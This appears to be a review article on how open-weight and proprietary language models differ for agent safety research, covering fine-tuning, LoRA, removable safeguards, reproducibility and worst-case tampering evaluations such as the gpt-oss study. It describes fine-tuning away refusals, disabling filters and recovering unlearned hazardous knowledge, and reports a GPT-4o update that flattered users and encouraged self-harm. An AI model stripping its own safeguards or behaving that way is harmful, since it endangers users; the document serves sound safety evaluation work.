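# Open-weight and proprietary language models in agent research: how fine-tuning access changes safety evaluation

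## Open weights, API access and fine-tuning: the terms and the mechanism

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights and offers the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the provider's servers. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 models are proprietary, though OpenAI has also published open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Researchers use both kinds to study AI agents, which are language models that act in several steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind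 the best proprietary ones.

For safety research, the main difference is that anyone with the weights can train the model further, on any data, and end up with a model that behaves differently from the one its developer tested. A safety test of the published model therefore does not cover the many models that people can make from it.

### Weights, models and agents

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units, each connected to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of a connection. The model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through the layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to some target. Developers first train the model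 on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model, and then on smaller and more selective material, which turns the base model into a usable assistant.

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus some code to run it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes. A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate list of safety rules, so any training that changes those weights can also change that tendency.

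A model alone answers one prompt at a time. It has no memory between calls, and it can output a request for a tool but cannot run one. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts models for download, gives the usual formula, agent = model + harness. The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model its instructions, the task and a description of the tools. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It also trims the text when it grows too long and controls when the process ends. In the broad sense, "harness" covers everything in the agent except the model, though some writers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and reserve "harness" for the loop that calls the model and runs the tools.

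Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent's score measures the harness and the model working together. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of general tasks the open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 percentage points across harnesses, and that no harness was best for all ten models compared.

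Some of these score gaps come from how the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The paper also notes that earlier work had not checked whether changing the harness shifts a score more than rerunning the same harness does. Its own tests found real effects, but only in particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect varied by model. Anyone comparing an open-weight agent with a proprietary one should at least run both in the same harness, though that harness may still suit one model better.

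### Open-weight and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though news reports often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI, and requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters (including the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

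An open-weight release can fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's standard. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) require only that an open-weight model come with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), an account of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Llama meets this requirement but not the Initiative's standard, because Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and publishes no training code. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, comes closer to the Initiative's standard because its weights, data and code are all available, though with some limits on use.

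The missing training data matters much more to a researcher who wants to explain a model's behaviour than to someone who wants to change it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, requires the weights but not the original training data.

### Levels of access

Several kinds of access fall between a chat window and a full download. They differ in what users can see of the model and what they can change.

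| Level of access | What the user can see | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The text of the answer | The request, and whatever settings the app offers |
| API | The answer and any tool requests, delivered to the user's own program | The instructions, the tools, the rest of the harness and some settings for how the system picks tokens |
| API with token probabilities | In addition, how probable each output token was | The same as with the API |
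| Hosted fine-tuning | Outputs of the customised model, and training scores that the provider reports | The weights, indirectly, through data and methods that the provider accepts |
| Full weights | Every weight, every internal state and the complete probability distribution | Everything, including the weights, the code and any filters |

A chat app gives the least information because the model is only one component of the product. Michaelov and colleagues describe it as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may include instructions the provider puts before every conversation, filters, a web search or more than one model. A refusal might come from the weights or from a filter, and the user can't tell which. An API reduces this uncertainty because the user writes the harness, but the provider's own components can still affect the answer.

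Token probabilities make measurement more precise. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 2% of the time. A tester who sees only text will need about 50 attempts, on average, to observe this once, whereas a tester with token probabilities may be able to read the figure from a single run. Asking the model to state its own probabilities is not a substitute, because nothing guarantees that its answer matches the probabilities it computes. OpenAI offers token probabilities as an option in its API. But providers have a reason to be careful with them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

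With hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains the model on its own servers with the customer's data. The customer uses the customised model through the API and never receives the weights. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs.

Charnock and colleagues divide model access into black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box (which includes token probabilities and fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box (everything inside the model). Their scheme is for outside evaluators, and it shows that they can have deep access without possessing the weights. A developer can let an evaluator examine a model's internal states through a special API while keeping the weights on its own servers. The general public gets white-box access only by downloading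 the weights.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the responses the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes these as examples of correct responses, often written by people. For a prompt x and a desired response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to raise the sum

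log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For every weight, the algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the sum, then shifts the weight in the direction that raises it. After training on many examples, the model also produces the desired kind of response to new prompts.

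In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether the model picks the correct verdict from "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half comes from a second model that rates the explanation from 0 to 1. For an agent, the grader usually scores a complete run. The model works through a task in the harness, and the grader checks the result at the end, for example whether a repaired program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning suits agent work because many sequences of actions can solve the same task, and nobody has to write out the right one in advance.

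Developers use both methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Other people can use both to teach it something else.

### LoRA: changing a model with a small file

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each customised version is as large as the original model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and storage.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. When a list x of k numbers reaches it, the layer computes Wx, a list of d numbers. Fine-tuning adds some change to W. LoRA leaves W frozen and builds the change out of two thin matrices:

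W' = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer chooses r, called the rank, to be far smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. The layer's output becomes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the k input numbers to r, and B expands those r numbers to d. Before training, A holds small random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the original model.

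For a matrix of 4096 by 4096 and a rank of 16, the count goes as follows.

- W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 values, all frozen.
- B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 values, and A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536.
- Training therefore adjusts 131,072 values, which is 1/128 of the size of W, or about 0.8%.

Although the number of trained values is only 0.8% of the number in the matrix, every one of the 16.8 million values in W' can differ from its counterpart in W, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The low rank limits the change to responding to at most 16 independent patterns in the layer's input. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs more than a few. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288, and across four models LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Those were tasks from 2021,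 such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trained values.

LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the frozen weights, so the trainer still needs hardware that can hold the whole model. The file saved after training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes when LoRA used a rank of 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes with full fine-tuning.

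The small file, called a LoRA adapter, is easy to share. It does nothing without the original weights, but anyone can get those for an open-weight model. A user can keep one copy of the model and swap adapters for different tasks, or merge an adapter into the model by adding BA to W once and saving the sum. *BaLoRA* (2026), which presents a recent variant of the method, restates that the merged model takes no more compute to run than the original. The merged model also has the same shape and size as any other version of the model.

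Training an adapter requires W, because the algorithm has to run the complete model to work out how A and B should change. Customers of a proprietary model don't have W, so they depend on the provider to train the adapter for them.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights through training. Most commonly, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or apply "unlearning" methods that try to suppress such knowledge afterwards. System-level safeguards work outside the weights. Filters screen requests and answers, monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse, and the provider can close a user's account.

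A proprietary model reached through an API has safeguards both in the model itself and in the system around it. When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the model-level safeguards necessarily come with it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools valuable but call it trivial for the user to switch them off. The developer cannot monitor use or ban accounts when the model runs on a private machine. A company that serves an open-weight model through its own API can add filters and monitoring, but these apply only to that company's customers.

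Agents complicate the division a little because some protections belong to the harness. The harness may run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions away from real systems, and may require a person's approval for risky steps. Whoever runs the harness controls these protections, and this is often the user, even with an API. A researcher who builds an agent on a proprietary model can therefore remove the sandbox but not the provider's filters, while one who downloads the weights can remove both.

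An open-weight model relies on the safeguards its developer trained into it, and a user can change those by retraining the model. Researchers use the term "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal states that weaken its safeguards, whether on purpose or by accident. Casper and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on harmless data has brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released.

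### Modification, monitoring and recall

Users have the weights of an open-weight model but not of a proprietary one, which leads to three differences. First, users can modify an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this burdensome. Proprietary models are also vulnerable, since several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used providers' fine-tuning APIs. But the provider decides which training data to accept, and can test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

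Nobody can centrally monitor the use of an open-weight model. An API provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms, but when people run a model on their own computers, the developer receives no records. Many users want this because it keeps sensitive data away from other companies. It also makes it hard for the developer, regulators and researchers to know how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

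Finally, a developer cannot withdraw weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere still work. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A proprietary model would be in much the same position if its weights were stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

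## How agent researchers choose a model

Researchers often choose a language model without explaining why. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys showing that scientists commonly use proprietary models and in many areas use them more each year. They knew of only one publication venue policy on model choice, which tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with proprietary models. They argue that the choice should depend on the kind of conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

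| What the researcher wants to establish | Is a proprietary model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a thing at all | Yes | Yes |
| A solution that people can check independently, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| How a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| How two models compare | Only if, in addition, the behaviour comes from the models and not from filters or other components | Yes |
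| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Only if, in addition, the provider reveals more than the text of the answer | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though the researcher may need the training data or code |

The "only if" entries hold in principle. In practice, Michaelov and colleagues think that current proprietary services rarely meet the conditions.

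Agent safety studies can fall in any of these rows. If a proprietary agent leaks a password once, the record of that run proves that it can happen. A team that reports the agent leaks passwords in 12% of runs is also making a claim about future runs, which holds only while the system stays the same.

### Fixing the version

Suppose a team finds in March that an agent carries out 20% of harmful requests. The team rewrites the agent's instructions, tests again in June and gets 12%. If the provider changed the model in between, the team can't tell whether the new instructions helped.

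Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun that part of the comparison.

Providers offer dated versions, which reduces the problem. But Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that lets users pick an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives them good reason to trust both promises. OpenAI's API also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that a researcher can use the fingerprint to notice a change but not to go back to the earlier configuration.

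Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep them, and can prove that the file hasn't changed by computing a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its first reason for using an open-weight model. Alisch and colleagues put 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself, on three simulated social platforms with no task. They ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point to see whether the same pairs of agents would become regular contacts. For a valid comparison, the runs could differ only through the random choice of tokens and the timing that follows from it. If a provider had updated the model partway through the series, the later runs would have been a different experiment, so they fixed both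 the weights and the software serving them by digest. They used a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for only one run and did not claim that its results would repeat.

With the main model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, some pairs formed repeatedly, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. This didn't happen in ten runs with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The Gemini agents kept up regular contact with an average of 39 of their 49 possible partners, compared with about three for the Qwen agents. Using a fixed model version made the finding repeatable for Qwen, but didn't mean it would hold for other models.

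Outsiders still can't fully repeat the experiment, even though anyone can download the same Qwen weights. The software that runs the live world is proprietary, and Alisch and colleagues have not released it, so outsiders would have to rebuild that world themselves. Researchers need to preserve an agent's harness and environment as much as its model.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical answers either. Researchers often set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero so that the model always picks the likeliest one. Baltes and colleagues warn that outputs can still differ, because tiny rounding differences on the graphics chips (GPUs) sometimes change which token is likeliest, which can change all the text after it. They advise researchers to keep the raw outputs as well as the settings.

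### How well published studies hold up

The best figures on reproducibility come from software engineering, where researchers use language models to write, test and repair code. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes et al., 2025) examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, along with any accompanying code and data, and recorded seven kinds of obstacle to repeating the work. Only 85 papers (13.3%) had none. Restricted access or unclear legal terms affected 35.9%, missing or unusable code 35.5%, and missing version details 32.2%.

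These numbers are weaker evidence against proprietary models than they may look. Siddiq and colleagues counted any reliance on proprietary tools as an access problem, so the 35.9% partly reflects how many papers used such tools. "Missing version details" covers datasets and software libraries as well as models. The share of papers with version problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025, and Siddiq and colleagues connect the rise to commercial APIs. But the recent papers in their sample come mainly from three leading conferences, while the older ones come from a wider mix. Their main analyses also compare papers by year, quality badge and venue, not by whether they used open-weight or proprietary models. A badge was little guarantee against version problems, which affected 17 of the 34 papers from 2025 that had earned one.

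In a smaller check, which Baltes and colleagues cite, researchers went further and tried to run the experiments. They started with 85 papers on language models from two 2024 conferences, 18 of which used OpenAI models and provided code or data. Only five of those 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The other thirteen were too incomplete to run, so changes in OpenAI's models did not cause those failures, and using an open-weight model would not have prevented them.

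Advice on choosing a model varies in strictness. Michaelov and colleagues tell researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and would let reviewers reject a paper that relies on a proprietary model without justifying the choice and limiting its conclusions. Baltes and colleagues are more lenient. They say authors *must* report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study, and *should* also run an open-weight model as a baseline for comparison. They accept that a baseline is sometimes impractical, for example when human participants would have to do every task twice. Siddiq and colleagues also recommend an open baseline for studies of proprietary models. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar suggest that social scientists start with small, open models and validate the whole procedure on their own task,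 since a good score on a public benchmark doesn't show that a model measures what they want to measure.

If a paper's main claim is about GPT-6, adding the recommended open baseline, such as a reproducible result for Qwen, doesn't make that claim easier to check. The baseline does help explain why later results differ. If a later team reproduces the open-weight result but not the proprietary one, its setup is probably sound and the proprietary system has probably changed.

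### Internal states, reasoning text and fine-tuning

Some experiments require access to a model's weights. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, studied whether the amount of ordinary work an agent has done in a session affects how readily it does harm. They wrote 400 harmful requests for agents with tools such as email, banking and file management, and presented each one after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 harmless tasks. All seven open-weight models they tested were least safe at the start of the session. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of the requests when they came first and on 57.8% after twenty tasks. For the safest model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, the figure rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.

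Sun and colleagues then looked for the change inside the models. They recorded each model's internal state as it began to answer a harmful request, reduced these states to two dimensions and found that a straight line separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones with more than 90% accuracy. As the number of earlier tasks grew, the states for the same requests moved across the line to the safe side. They could have measured the change in behaviour through an ordinary API, but not this shift. They name access to internal states as one of three reasons for using only open-weight models.

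Alisch and colleagues needed access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The team used probes, simple formulas that estimate some property from a model's internal state, to score the emotions and traits that agents expressed in this text. The scores helped predict what an agent would do hours later. The team writes that proprietary services either hide the raw reasoning or return a summary. The probes had been calibrated on the raw text, so even a good summary would have been the wrong input.

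A researcher with the weights can also retrain the model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. Its safety scores rose, but its accuracy on a benchmark of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%, because it had largely stopped calling tools. The safety scores alone would have made the training look successful. With hosted fine-tuning, a researcher can't follow Baltes and colleagues' advice to publish the resulting weights for others to examine.

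### Filters that confound the test

The third reason Sun and colleagues give is that many proprietary APIs block harmful test requests before the model can respond, so the experiment measures the filter. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way to avoid this when studying the model alone. They say a researcher could evaluate the whole product, including its filters, if its version were stable.

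In a hypothetical test, a team sends 400 harmful requests to a proprietary agent. A filter blocks 120 of them, and the agent refuses 140 of the 280 that get through. Together they stop 260 requests, or 65%. If the API doesn't indicate which refusals came from the filter, the team has only this combined figure and can't tell that the agent refused 50% of the requests that reached it.

Even if the API reveals which requests the filter blocked, the team still doesn't know how safe the model is. The filter blocked 120 of the 400 requests, and the model refused half of the rest. The blocked requests were probably the most blatant ones, which the model might have refused anyway. The model's own refusal rate would be 65% if it had refused all 120 and 35% if it had refused none of them, and the team can't narrow that range from the data. With an open-weight model, the team can switch off any filter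 and send all 400 requests straight to the model.

A researcher who wants to know how much harm a product allows needs to test its filter too. The filter is a problem only when the researcher uses the product's refusal rate as evidence about the model.

### Cost and hardware

Open-weight models cost nothing to download but can be expensive to run. The main model in the study by Alisch and colleagues has 122 billion weights, and the team ran eight copies on four Nvidia H100 GPUs each, for a total of 32. The strongest open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, it needs 5.6 terabytes for the weights alone, enough to fill 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed versions need less memory, but compression can change the outputs. The much smaller Qwen3-4B fits in about 8 gigabytes.

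API users don't need hardware to run the model, but they pay for every token, and the cost adds up quickly in agent research because a single task can take many calls. Sun and colleagues give cost as their remaining reason. They tested seven models with eight versions of the conversation history, at eight lengths and in three runs. If they used all 400 requests in every combination, they ran 537,600 conversations, some with twenty completed tasks before the request being tested. They used a proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether each agent had behaved safely, but a judge can read a finished conversation in one call, while the agent may need dozens of calls to produce it.

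A researcher can also rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. Michaelov and colleagues consider this enough to solve the version problem, and mention publicly funded services that even expose internal states. But Alisch and colleagues wanted to be certain that nothing between their agents and the model altered the sampling settings, and they didn't think anyone could check that through a third party's API. Renting seems adequate for most behavioural studies if the host states the version and any compression, because a reader who doubts the results can run the same weights elsewhere. However, researchers who rent give up control over where sensitive data is stored, which Stoltz and colleagues value.

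### The case for proprietary models

Proprietary models are easier to use because the provider handles the hardware and serving software, so a small group can start work the same day. Michaelov and colleagues accept this but argue that an unreliable inference is still unreliable even if the model is convenient.

A stronger argument for studying proprietary models is relevance. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, many of them through proprietary products. Michaelov and colleagues agree that researchers who study the effects of AI on people should generally study the systems people actually use, and that a single documented harm in such a system can matter immediately. Findings from open-weight models may not apply to these systems. Sun and colleagues, for example, write that the weakness they found exists in all deployed agents, but their evidence comes from seven open-weight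 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. The pattern held in four model families, which makes it plausible elsewhere, but doesn't establish that a much larger proprietary agent behind a filter has the same weakness, or has it to a degree that matters.

Capability also matters when choosing a model. A weak agent may fail to carry out a harmful task because it can't manage the steps, and a careless evaluator will count that as safe behaviour. Some risks may also appear only in agents that can plan and act over long periods. Michaelov and colleagues warn against choosing a proprietary model because of its reported scores alone, since outsiders can't verify what produced them. This is a fair objection to claims that one model is better designed than another. It matters less when researchers want to know what the most capable agents will do, because a proprietary agent that completes a dangerous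 task shows that such agents can do so.

### How large the capability gap is

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the best proprietary ones, depending on the test. The measure closest to agent research comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. At least 40% of its October index is agent tasks, such as changing real software projects and doing scientific work in a terminal. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open-weight entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, so the gap to anything a researcher could download was at least 12 points. Artificial Analysis puts the previous gap at 3 points, but it replaced several of its tests in the same update, so the wider gap does not by itself show that open-weight models fell further behind.

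Other measurements express the gap as the time since proprietary models reached the same level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on general capability between January and May 2026. The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

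The measured gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on tests with public ones. One possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests, in which case public scores would overstate the models' ability.

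Many researchers also use models much weaker than the best open-weight model. Sun and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The agents in a study like theirs are therefore probably much more than a few months behind the best proprietary agents.

### One team, four questions

A team studying whether agents refuse harmful tool calls, such as one that moves money out of someone else's bank account, could be asking any of four questions. These questions require different kinds of access to the model.

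| Question | Access needed | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent that people use today stop the request? | The product itself, or the API with the provider's filters on | One system, in one configuration, on the date of the test |
| Does the model itself refuse, and does this change over a long session? | Open weights at a fixed version, with no filters | The tested models, in the tested harness |
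| What differs inside the model when it refuses and when it complies? | Internal states, which in practice usually means open weights | The tested models |
| Does the refusal survive further training? | Weights that the team can retrain, or the provider's own fine-tuning service | The tested models and kinds of training |

For the first question, the team should use the harness that customers use. Baltes and colleagues note that companies keep much of the software around agents such as Claude Code private, so a home-made harness connected to the same model would be a different product. The team can't answer this question with an open-weight model unless the product runs on that model.

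To answer the second question, a team has to run many repetitions under controlled conditions, as Sun and colleagues did. To answer the third, it has to record the internal states of the same models. For the fourth, the team has to test each model before and after training, and should also check that the trained model can still use its tools. Otherwise the team could mistake a model that has stopped calling tools for one that has become safer. With a proprietary model, the team can answer part of the fourth question through the provider's fine-tuning service, but only for training the provider permits.

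A mixed design is best when a team wants to explain an effect and also claim that it matters in practice. The team can find and analyse the effect in open-weight models, then run a much smaller check on proprietary agents. In Sun and colleagues' design, each open-weight model would go through 76,800 conversations. To check whether a proprietary agent also becomes safer over a session, the team could keep the natural conversation history and test each request at only two points, at the start and after twenty tasks. With 400 requests and three runs, that takes 2,400 conversations, about 3% of the number for each open-weight model.

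If the effect appears in both kinds of system, the team has good reason to think it is general. If it appears only in the open-weight models, the team can't tell from the API results whether the proprietary model is different or a filter intercepted the requests before they reached it. The team can then report only that the effect did not appear in the product as a whole.

Researchers need to take the same care with the judge model as with the agents. Sun and colleagues tested models that anyone can preserve but scored them with a proprietary model that Anthropic may one day withdraw. A team in that position can save every conversation, have people check a sample of the verdicts and score the same conversations with an open-weight judge. Later researchers can then rescore the conversations even if the original judge is no longer available.

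## Testing the worst case before release: the argument and the gpt-oss study

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do after other people train it further. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, mostly estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker can train the model to stop refusing or to get better at the harmful task itself. Their study, which OpenAI carried out on its own gpt-oss model, is the most thorough public attempt to test for the effects of such training before release.

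### As-released and worst-case evaluation

An as-released evaluation tests a model as its developer published it, while a worst-case evaluation tests the most dangerous version that someone could make from it with a stated amount of effort. The results can differ because a model that refuses every question about a dangerous subject scores zero on a test of that subject, whether or not it could answer correctly. Further training can also add abilities that the released model lacked, such as using a tool well.

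Tests of a model as released still show how it behaves when people use it unchanged. They also cover much of the misuse of a proprietary model, because the provider decides who may train it and on what. But the people most likely to misuse an open-weight model also have the strongest reason to modify it.

Worst-case risk can be written as a formula. Let M be the released model and B the attacker's budget, which includes money, data and skill. Let H(m) be the harm score of some version m, U(m) its usefulness on ordinary tasks, and d the largest loss of usefulness that the attacker would accept. Then

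W(M) = the highest H(m) among all versions m that cost at most B to make from M and have U(m) ≥ U(M) − d

H(M) is the score of the model as released. Leaving the model unchanged takes no resources, so M counts as one of the versions and W(M) can't be lower than H(M).

All numbers in the following example are invented. The harm score is the average grade, from 0 to 100, that an automated grader gives to the model's answers to dangerous requests.

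| Version | Cost to make | Harm score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | $0 | 4 | 80 |
| A: refusals removed | $200 | 41 | 79 |
| B: refusals removed carelessly | $500 | 63 | 52 |
| C: refusals removed, then training in the dangerous subject | $40,000 | 58 | 78 |
| D: the same as C on a larger scale | $3 million | 66 | 79 |

Suppose the budget is $100,000 and the attacker will accept a loss of five points of usefulness. Version D costs too much and version B has lost 28 points, so the worst case is version C. The worst-case risk score is 58, compared with 4 for the model as released. It would be 41 with a budget of $1,000 and 66 with $5 million, so a worst-case score means little unless the evaluator also states the budget.

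Version B shows why the definition needs to limit how much usefulness a model can lose. It answers every request, and the grader gives it credit for long, willing answers even when they are nonsense. For this reason, *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models under many kinds of tampering, measures general ability as well as harmfulness.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model's modified and released versions. They measured the gap for biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, and found that it grew with model size. Larger models presumably have more knowledge that refusals can hide. If so, testing models only as released will become more misleading as open-weight models improve.

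### Marginal risk

A worst-case score of 58 may not matter much if people can already download something just as dangerous. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = W(M) − the highest W(a) among the alternatives a that people already have

The alternatives include other models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator gives the attacker the same budget for each one.

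To continue the invented example, suppose the best alternative is an older open-weight model, Y. It scores 45 when testers use prompts to get around its refusals, and 56 when they spend $100,000 on fine-tuning it. The marginal risk of M is then 58 − 56 = 2 points. An evaluator who fine-tuned only M would calculate 58 − 45 = 13 and greatly overstate what the release adds.

Low marginal risk is weak reassurance if every developer relies on it. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 70, the best available model scores 56, and each new release adds two points. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 2, yet the seventh release reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of progression and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

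### What a search can show

Evaluators can't test every version that a budget allows, so they try some and report the highest score, which is a lower bound on W(M). If the evaluators in the example had tried only version A, they would have reported a worst case of 41, when the true one was 58. Finding a dangerous version shows that the model can be made dangerous, but if the search finds none, one may still exist. How reassuring that result is depends on how hard the evaluators looked.

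An estimate of marginal risk can be too high or too low, because it subtracts one lower bound from another. If the evaluator finds version C of M but doesn't fine-tune Y, the estimate is 13, which is too high. If the evaluator fine-tunes Y properly but finds only version A of M, the estimate is 41 − 56 = −15, and M looks less dangerous than what people already have.

When evaluators compare many versions of a model using noisy scores, the highest score tends to be partly luck, so they should test the winning version again on new questions.

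### Predicting failures under attacks nobody has tried

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied whether tampering tests can predict how a model will fail under attacks the evaluator hasn't tried. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved the model at eight points during training with each method and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

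They then tried eleven attacks on each model and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge came back. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six tampered with the model itself. Of those six, two disturbed the model's internal states, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless text. The prompt attacks stood in for attacks that an evaluator might not foresee.

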